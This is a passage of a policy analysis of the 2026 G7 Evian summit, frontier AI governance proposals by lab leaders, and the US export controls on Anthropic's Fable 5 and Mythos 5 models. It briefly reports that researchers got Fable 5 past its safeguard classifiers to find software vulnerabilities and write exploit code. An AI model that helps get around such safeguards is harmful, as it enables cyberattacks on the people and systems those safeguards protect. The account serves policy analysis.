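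| Subject | Digital ministers, 29 May | Leaders' growth statement, 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk from AI | Recognised it | Asked for information sharing and best practices |
| Chemical, biological and radiological misuse | Recognised it | Nothing |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Commended the new version and efforts to widen participation | Nothing |
| Comparing methods of risk assessment | Promised to start discussions in 2026 | Nothing |
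| Detecting AI-generated content | Planned more exchanges between experts | Nothing |
| AI risks in the financial sector | Nothing | Asked finance ministers and central banks to discuss them |

The leaders therefore took up cyber risk, assigned most of it to financial officials and did not address the rest of the ministers' work on secure AI. Ministers can still carry out their own declaration, but the leaders did not publicly back that work. In their call on minors, by contrast, the leaders welcomed by name the set of principles their ministers had adopted.

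The ministers' declaration is not strict either. Its verbs are "recognize", "acknowledge" and "commend", and it has no capability thresholds or testing duties. But it does name the dangers and the organisations that should discuss them. It also mentions a French "meta-detector", which runs several programs for spotting AI-generated content and lets users compare the results.

### Claims that go further than the text

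The growth statement does not limit the capabilities of AI models or name China. Some accounts of the summit overstated the leaders' agreement, and one claim was that they had agreed to such a limit in order to hold back China. The closest wording in the statement is a mention of "the risk of technology leakage" in strategic sectors, in a passage on supply chains. The leaders also discussed the trusted partners plan but did not put it in the statement. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report, the plan would let allied countries or companies use restricted American models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. It would widen access to powerful models, unlike a cap on capabilities, which would restrict everyone.

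The same report also overstated what the joint statement asked for. According to the report, the leaders would task finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts with "assessing" how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. The leaders had asked finance ministers and central bankers only to "discuss" these matters, and had not asked the cybersecurity experts to look at productivity or jobs.

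Bitter writes that the leaders "unanimously agreed" to share data and to pursue "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. This agreement is almost certainly part of the ten commitments on minors' safety and concerns the systems that children use. The words are not in the growth statement, and Kirton's inventory lists no other AI commitments. The same agreement on frontier AI would have been the summit's most important result on that subject.

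### Verdicts on the summit

Researchers at the University of Toronto disagree about how much the leaders achieved on AI. Bitter acknowledges that the leaders made fewer digital commitments than in 2025 but argues that the substance "more than compensated" for the smaller number, citing the session with the executives and the passage on the cyber expert group. Kirton gives the whole summit an A− for its performance on subjects such as Ukraine, development and health. He is more critical on AI, writing that the leaders made 172 commitments but neither advanced nor reaffirmed the 70 on AI and quantum technology from Kananaskis.

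The group's scorecard falls somewhere in between. van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met*, compiled grades for goals that analysts had written down before the summit, and the digital economy came out at 72 percent, a B−. The average hides a wide spread:

| Goal | Grade |
|---|---|
| A safe digital space for minors | A+ |
| Encryption that can withstand quantum computers | A− |
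| Cooperation on assessing and reducing AI risks | B |
| Safe, reliable and human-centred AI | B− |
| Energy for AI | F |

The B grade for cooperation on AI risks looks too high. The goal was to strengthen cooperation on "risk assessment, evaluation, and mitigation frameworks", and the analyst cited the request to finance ministers and the encouragement to cybersecurity agencies as evidence. Neither mentions a framework for evaluating models. The evidence for the goal of safe and human-centred AI was a sentence about children's use of chatbots. The analysts could grade only the texts the leaders had adopted, which contained little about frontier models.

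Kirton also collects the views of critics. Soumaya Keynes of the Financial Times called the leaders "utterly predictable", though she was referring to their handling of global economic imbalances. Eliana Tiritilli, another Toronto analyst, argued that the leaders made progress on a narrow range of issues close to President Donald Trump's priorities because the others had adapted the meeting to his style of diplomacy. Her argument fits the frontier AI passage well. The members could all accept talks about protecting banks, but common rules for American laboratories would have required Trump to agree to outside limits a few days after his government had acted alone.

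### What came of the finance and cyber tasks

The finance ministers did more than the leaders had asked. They met central bank governors in Bangkok on 15 October 2026 and approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI, Japanese finance minister Satsuki Katayama told reporters. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imagined emergency and decide how they would respond, without touching real systems. A Japanese official said in The Indian Express's *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* that finance authorities would simulate AI-driven attacks, test their existing procedures and revise their manuals. Private banks might join some of the simulations.

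The French presidency was more reserved, reporting in its communiqué only that ministers and governors "discussed" the effect of frontier models on cyber risk in finance and ways to prepare together, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*. The Italian news agency took this as partial confirmation of an earlier Financial Times report, and described the planned exercises as a way to judge how dangerous frontier AI agents are. Katayama and her official said instead that the exercises test the authorities' response, not the models. Their account is better supported, since Katayama attended the meeting as a minister.

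EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that officials had still not announced a date for the exercises two days after the meeting. It is also unclear how much the exercises resulted from the Evian summit, since finance ministries had enough reason to prepare without a request from their leaders. Katayama said that finance deputies had been discussing the idea, and the International Monetary Fund had warned that same week that an AI-enabled attack on a critical financial service could damage confidence.

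The most concrete work in the cyber track came before the summit. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) met in Paris on 27 May. It brings together national cybersecurity authorities and is separate from the finance track's expert group. The group welcomed a document by Germany and Italy on the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, a list of a system's components that helps its users quickly check whether a flaw found in one of them affects them. It also warned of attackers who tamper with models or steal data from them, and advised organisations to repair the most critical weaknesses first, because AI was speeding up the discovery of new ones.

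Three weeks before the leaders encouraged "further dialogue", the working group scheduled a second meeting for the autumn, to finish its work before the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. Their encouragement added no task to that programme. The leaders also did not ask either cyber group to publish a report, so outsiders have no agreed way to tell whether governments now share more information about frontier models than they did in June.

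The leaders' growth statement did not ask digital ministers to return to the subject, but they did. They met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people, and France issued a chair's statement on frontier AI that suggested a high-level expert group as an option, Akinai reports. Such a group would go beyond anything in the Evian text, but only France has put its name to the idea, and its presidency ends on 31 December.

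## What heads of government and lab executives want from global AI rules

At Evian, most of the leaders wanted reliable access to American models and a say in the standards for them. President Donald Trump wanted American companies to stay ahead of China and resisted binding rules. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked for outside testing under American leadership, though they disagreed about who should be able to stop a release. By September the argument had widened to include whether companies should build the most powerful models more slowly.

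### Governments that depend on American models

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, made the broadest case for regulation. He told reporters at the end of the summit that regulation had "now become imperative", in the Associated Press translation in Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI on last day* (2026). The official English text, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), has the milder "become clear". Macron wanted international regulation to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten cybersecurity.

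US officials had similar fears when they barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models five days earlier. Macron called it "a good thing" that they recognised the danger, but described their response as in some ways "strictly nationalist". He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment, according to a Reuters report in Japan Today. That is persuasive for ordinary office software, where customers have alternatives, but a bank that needs the best available tool for finding flaws in its own systems might buy American AI anyway.

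Macron proposed a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share what they learn about security threats. He said ministers would finish the work in September. He told reporters that the leaders had agreed on this, but none of the nine texts they adopted mentions such a platform. Macron's precedent was the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which France and Canada had weakened to bring the United States in. He said governments now had to go further, but he did not explain why the United States would accept more this time.

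Canadian prime minister Mark Carney wanted countries to depend less on a small number of AI providers and warned that ignoring the recent interruption would be a mistake, according to Financial Express. Yet he agreed at the lunch that the United States could lead an AI coalition, according to a CNBC report cited in The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*. The two positions are compatible, since a government can spread its everyday purchases among several suppliers and still want American standards for the most dangerous models. But Canada cannot find alternative suppliers for a capability that only one or two American companies have.

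Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, asked for access as a partner. "We test planes before flying them," she said at the lunch, according to Reuters, and she suggested that Europe and the United States could lead on AI safety as they had in aviation. She also said that their financial systems are connected, which implies that an attack on a poorly defended European bank could hurt American ones. Officials in Brussels accepted that serious risks justified safeguards but argued that these should not discriminate against trusted partners, Euronews (2026) reported. German chancellor Friedrich Merz also wanted Europe to work with Washington to keep the technology available to all countries, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026).

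The aviation comparison overstates Europe's power. The EU can require a company to test a model before selling it in Europe, but it cannot force the company to sell there or the US government to allow the sale. That may be why the Europeans avoided a public quarrel over the June order, and why von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly.

Indian prime minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, shared the concern about access. He argued that democracies need advanced models to protect critical infrastructure, according to people familiar with the discussion cited in *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom. Any country with critical infrastructure could make the same argument. Because Modi limited it to democracies, someone would have to decide which countries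 qualify, and India has no vote in the G7.

Japan has put much of its effort into promoting the Hiroshima code, and Britain into its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, often before release. Both governments would therefore gain from a coalition that used this existing work instead of starting again in Washington. However, neither the code nor the institute can compel an American developer to cooperate.

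### Trump's preference for voluntary rules

After the lunch, Trump said that AI was "both great and could be bad" and that the United States was leading China, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). His administration did not want to hold back American innovation in that race. It had opposed anything like a drug regulator for AI and preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order introduced voluntary safety testing for the largest laboratories, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called the government's review of his company's Astra model a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

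In practice the administration restrained two developers within weeks. It forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, and then OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners. Fortune (2026) described officials as restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems with few rules and little transparency. The main weakness of Trump's position is that officials still intervened without binding rules, so no company or ally could know in advance what would lead officials to stop a model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately admitted a completely hands-off approach could not last.

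Trump kept to voluntary rules in the autumn. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported at the end of September. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

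An auditor may find that a company has broken its promises under the accord, but the accord gives the auditor no legal power to hold back a model. Only one government and six American companies signed it, so it also did not meet the allies' demand for a say.

### Three proposals from the laboratories

Altman told the leaders at Evian not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026), an AFP report. He argued that technologists know a great deal about AI but have no special wisdom about humanity, so citizens of the free world should make the rules. He also said that OpenAI, as an American company, would follow American law. That promise was awkward for most of the leaders present, because their citizens also belong to the free world but do not elect American lawmakers.

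Altman explained his plan further in the Financial Times in early July. He proposed an American-led forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make models available to countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Access to the models would be governments' incentive to comply. SiliconANGLE says it is unclear how the rules would be enforced, because inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but outsiders can see very little of what happens in the data centres where companies train models.

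Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a stricter proposal a week before the lunch. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the United States should regulate the most powerful models as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

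Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the federal government would oversee it. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before developers could offer them in the American market. Models below the frontier, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

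Each of the three took an existing organisation as a model:

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator | FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers | International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites |
| Who decides | The US government, after outside testing | A standards body under federal oversight | An American-led international forum |
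| When rules bind | From the start | After a voluntary period | When countries and companies join to get access |
| China | Members deny it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Its frontier models could face the same tests as others | No stated ban, but participants must follow the rules |

Hassabis's version attracted the most support. Altman, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Elon Musk and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised it, and Fortune (2026) adds Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Jack Dorsey of Block. The plan was easy for companies to endorse because its first stage placed no obligations on them. The White House was also reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to a Bloomberg report that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite at the Council on Foreign Relations. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis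 calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped to have the new body working before the end of 2026.

### Who would set the standards

All three executives wanted the United States to lead, for the practical reason that a test Washington opposed would be hard to impose on American companies. American leadership would also determine who gets the models. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters after the lunch that common standards could be a "pathway" to continued access. An ally that rejected an American standard might lose both access to the models and influence over the rules.

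Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, objected to this at Evian. He told reporters for Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) that a company becomes unassailable abroad by "owning the standards and enforcing them". Mensch has an interest in making this argument because he competes with the American companies, but the risk is real. Hassabis would put independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board of his standards body, but does not mention seats for foreign governments.

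Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and her co-writers want an international agency and hope UN talks can begin to build it. They concede that Altman's forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but they do not want a few companies or powerful states to direct the technology. Such an agency would have a stronger claim to speak for countries outside the G7. It would also take longer to create and would still need the American government to let its inspectors in.

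### Whether democracies should organise before they talk to China

Amodei has the most developed plan for a coalition of democracies. It would start with countries that already share its values and gradually admit others willing to meet its standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. Members would keep authority over their own affairs but coordinate safety rules, share the economic benefits of AI, use AI to defend one another, and protect one another from hostile uses of it. They would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny both to adversaries. At the lunch he reportedly called for trade in chips and critical components that excludes China.

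He also wants members to have safeguards against AI-powered repression, similar to those he proposes for the United States. These include banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and preventing the government from analysing personal data bought in bulk from companies. Amodei writes that current American law allows such purchases, so by his own standard the United States, which is meant to lead the coalition, would have to change its laws to qualify.

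Accounts of the lunch present Amodei and Hassabis as jointly backing an American-led coalition. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, relies on two anonymous people who spoke to CNBC. The Policy Center for the New South adds that both men reportedly favoured tighter controls on exporting sensitive technology to China. But Hassabis did not ask for export controls in the essay he published four weeks later. He wrote that the tests could apply to frontier models from any country, and hoped that an American start would lead to an international consensus. A Chinese developer could in principle pass his tests and sell in the United States, whereas under Amodei's plan it should have trouble getting the chips.

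Amodei thinks democracies should organise first to gain bargaining power. They should make membership attractive and exclusion disadvantageous, so that other governments have a reason to accept the coalition's standards. If those governments still refuse, the members would at least be in a better position to contain them. China came up several times at the lunch, according to Politico, and rivalry with Beijing gave Trump and the Europeans something to agree on.

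Critics think the same features cause division. The Decoder, a technology news site, called Amodei's plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Chinese leaders, who are losing access to chips, may well see a later proposal for joint limits as another attempt to hold them back. Brookings notes that China is building a World AI Cooperation Organization, which may also give countries that dislike the American terms an alternative.

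Amodei's own timetable is a more serious problem for his plan. He expects AI of immense military and economic power in a year or two if present trends continue. A coalition that admits countries step by step could easily take longer to build, so if he is right, democracies cannot wait until it is finished to negotiate with China.

Governments could discuss accidents and dangerous uses of AI with Beijing while restricting its supply of chips. G7 members and their partners have already held talks with China on another subject, global economic imbalances, in an 11 June videoconference that Macron called the first such exchange in over 20 years. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, and warned that AI could endanger everyone, the Associated Press reported. Two days later, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue without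 waiting for a coalition of democracies.

### Slower development or safer release

Most of the leaders at Evian wanted to make powerful models safe to use and then to use them. Testing before release suits that aim, but it does much less about dangers that arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally. This limitation matters most for automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors, because a company could speed up its own research with a model it never releases.

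In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not call for a pause. They argued that no company or country can slow down alone, because its competitors would carry on.

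The signatories therefore wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Fortune describes the usual objection, that slowing down would give China an advantage. It also describes the reply of some experts, who favour an agreement with mutual limits and verification, like those on nuclear arms. Such an agreement would answer the objection only if verification worked, because neither side would accept limits while suspecting the other of secretly training a better model.

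Hassabis had already written in July that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories if the situation became serious enough. Amodei's position changed more over the summer. In June he concentrated on blocking dangerous releases and warned against adopting stronger measures before the evidence supported them. On 12 September he published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too.

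Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His example shows that a company can choose to hold back a model, but it does not address the employees' worry about competition. A company that delays one model may lose customers to a rival that does not, and may be less willing to delay the next.

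Anthropic and OpenAI agreed most readily to the part of Amodei's plan that would slow them down least, which was to place evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators can see problems earlier than outsiders can, and might report that a company is moving too fast, but without an agreed limit the company can continue anyway. The accord of 29 September, which both companies signed along with Meta, did not set a limit.

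### Whether the labs expect the rules to bind them

Some critics suspect that the labs ask for global rules because they don't expect to follow them. An international agreement could take years, and a company can look responsible in the meantime. Other critics worry that the rules will suit the companies that helped write them. Axios observed in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff they would need for a complicated certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find such a process much harder.

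*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before it called for laboratories to slow down or pause. The timing gives Anthropic a possible motive, since a slower race could protect a company already among the leaders. It does not show that the call was insincere, and a public company would also face pressure from shareholders to keep growing.

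The executives reply that they are asking for rules on themselves. Hassabis and Amodei would apply their rules only to the most powerful models. That would exempt most small developers, but not a challenger such as Mistral AI if it reached the frontier. Altman presented his forum as a check on the commercial pressure that leads laboratories to race unsafely. Amodei writes that people are right to worry about AI's risks, and that the problem is not only one of public relations.

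Their conduct partly supports the suspicion. Anthropic backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic goes further than the California and New York laws, proposing that frontier developers publish regular risk reports and have independent evaluators review them. The company has also promised substantial money to promote its proposals. Anthropic would have to meet these requirements itself, but it already does much of this work, so the rules would burden it less than a rival that does not. Amodei also admits to mixed feelings about SB 1047, a stricter California bill from 2024, because he thinks early rules can miss the real dangers.

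OpenAI has fewer binding commitments to show. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's work in several technical and industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped found. Such work can produce useful standards, but a company can leave a voluntary body. The first Hiroshima reports are a fair test of how these companies behave when nobody checks them. In its report, Anthropic mostly referred readers to its own website.

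Two days after Amodei asked for a government power to block dangerous models, the US government used export controls to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic complied, but said that the security problem officials had raised did not justify the order. The objection is consistent with Amodei's essay, in which he asked for outside assessment first and for protection against arbitrary decisions. A company that supports such a power may still dispute its use against its own product, so a law creating the power would have to set out who hears the dispute and whether the model stays offline until they decide.

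## Access to American models and the trusted partners plan

For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. G7 leaders met at Evian during the ban and discussed a plan to restore access for "trusted partners". The department lifted the controls before the leaders had agreed on a plan, and the plan appears not to have become a formal G7 scheme by early December. Allies instead sought access through separate talks with Washington and Anthropic, while trying to depend less on both.

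### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help an attacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work, as the company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

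| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick bars foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 15–17 June | Allies discuss the trusted partners plan with US officials at Evian |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
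| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

The dispute began when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

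Anthropic replied that the technique revealed nothing special about its new models. In its own tests, several older and weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Outsiders had little other evidence to compare with Anthropic's account. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision and the criteria for reversing it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

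### The legal instrument

Accounts differ on who issued the June order and in what form. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* attributes it to President Donald Trump. Trump did sign an executive order on AI on 2 June, but it set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government. The restriction on Anthropic came in a letter from Lutnick dated 12 June. He told the company to apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting the models, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

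Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The department has often sent them to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, came close to official confirmation when he answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. He said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

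Under the US "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick treated access to the models in the same way. A French engineer in Boston who was not a US permanent resident therefore needed a licence, just as one in Paris did. Anthropic's foreign employees needed one too.

A rule about nationality shut the service worldwide because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' citizenship in real time. Blocking users abroad would not have been enough, since many foreign nationals live in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests come through other companies' software, such as a coding tool with the model built in, and Anthropic may not know who typed them. Anthropic's *Statement on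 the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The order took effect at once, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic turned both models off.

The order's legal basis was weak. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department does not yet have it. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict access for foreigners from every country, including allies.

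The government's best argument is that access can transfer some of a model's abilities even if the user never sees how it works. In a process called distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters this by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

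Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, but his department did not give up the power it had claimed. Kessler warned developers at the July hearing that the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

### What the leaders discussed at Evian

Allied representatives raised the trusted partners plan with Lutnick at the summit's opening dinner on 15 June. Three diplomatic sources said the plan would have exempted a "limited number" of partners from the ban (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). Partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

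Whether the partners are countries or companies would affect who decides which organizations get the model. If France were a partner, its government could presumably decide which hospitals and power companies needed the model most. If the partners were individual companies, Washington would make that choice, and a French hospital might have to ask an American official for help protecting its computers. The reports do not explain how Washington would choose partners, what they would have to promise, or whether it could remove them without notice.

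One of the diplomats said beforehand that the leaders would not issue a statement on the plan, and they did not. French president Emmanuel Macron still expected progress "in coming weeks", according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Lutnick lifted the controls less than two weeks later, so partners no longer needed an exemption from the ban.

### Access after the controls

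The term "trusted partners" was still used, but mostly for companies in the United States. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the listed organisations as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

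Under the executive order of 2 June, developers can also work with officials to choose trusted partners who get new models early. According to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, membership of the programme became one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, although companies were unsure how it worked. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

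In mid-July, Bitter still described the international plan only as a "reported" initiative. Some governments may have made private arrangements since then, but these would not be a G7 scheme with common terms.

Foreign organisations already had another route to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving the model to organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. At first the programme admitted only American participants, which frustrated foreign diplomats, as Kerry (2026) recalls in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. Anthropic then extended it to organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as health care, power and water. The countries included France, Germany, Italy and Japan, according to a Financial Times report cited in Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et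 c'est justement le problème*.

Accounts differ on how far this expansion had gone before the June order. Clubic writes that about 150 organisations already had access, while Axios describes 150 additional organisations that had yet to receive it. Mythos had caused much of the alarm about frontier AI, but according to Rose and colleagues, no European bank had it by 16 June. The next day, the G7 leaders asked finance officials to deal with the risks from frontier AI.

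When the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to foreign partners, but it wrote on 30 June that it was still working with the government to widen access for the rest of Glasswing's members, domestic and international. American officials therefore still had a say in who received the model.

The EU was negotiating separately with Anthropic and with Washington. On 1 July, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing and could meanwhile use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). An EU delegation was also in the United States to plan a regular technology dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier ruled out bargaining over EU legislation.

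Britain faced a different restriction. The US had asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, but reversed that request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### How allies hedged

In a speech at Davos in January, before the June order, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had called on "middle powers" to work together. Middle powers are countries with some international influence that cannot match the United States or China. He wanted them to cooperate on AI so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. A.J. Bhadelia, who heads government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments were coming to a similar view, that they would use American technology where possible and find ways around it elsewhere. Working around American technology is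 practical for everyday software but much harder for a tool like Mythos.

The European Commission had already proposed a package of laws to strengthen Europe's own cloud, AI and chip industries and reduce its reliance on American technology companies. It also plans "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. According to Kerry, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, called the June order "another wake-up call". The order gave the package's supporters a good argument, but new laws and computing centres take years, and critics quoted by Reuters think Europe is years behind its American rivals. Many other governments have similar ambitions, and Kerry counts about 135 publicly funded "sovereign AI" projects in 46 countries.

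The EU and several European countries also moved closer to Washington in late June, while the controls were still in force, by joining Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on. The United States had launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. US officials said it would reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that can use their position to pressure a country. The officials mainly had China in mind, but allies could have used the same phrase to describe their reliance on American models.

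On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. Britain and Japan were the only other G7 members to sign, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, expected Germany and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Canada, France and Italy were not among the signatories or those expected to sign.

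Pax Silica's signatories promised to protect sensitive AI technology from theft and smuggling, and to set up working groups on weak points in supply chains, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. These commitments mostly concern what goes into AI systems and how to keep them from rivals. Joining did not guarantee anyone access to the finished models, as the Europeans found when they signed in June.

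### Leverage and trust

Some see American control over access as a way to build common rules, because Washington can ask governments to meet security standards before they get the best models. Constantin reports that Canada favoured an American-led coalition at Evian, and other governments seem open to such a bargain. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls, so that everyone applies similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

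Kerry thinks the June order destroyed the trust such a bargain would need. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. President Barack Obama tried to reassure Americans by saying that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Kerry sees the same mistake in a rule that treats allies as adversaries because of their nationality. The Obama administration later published far more about its surveillance, but distrust persisted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

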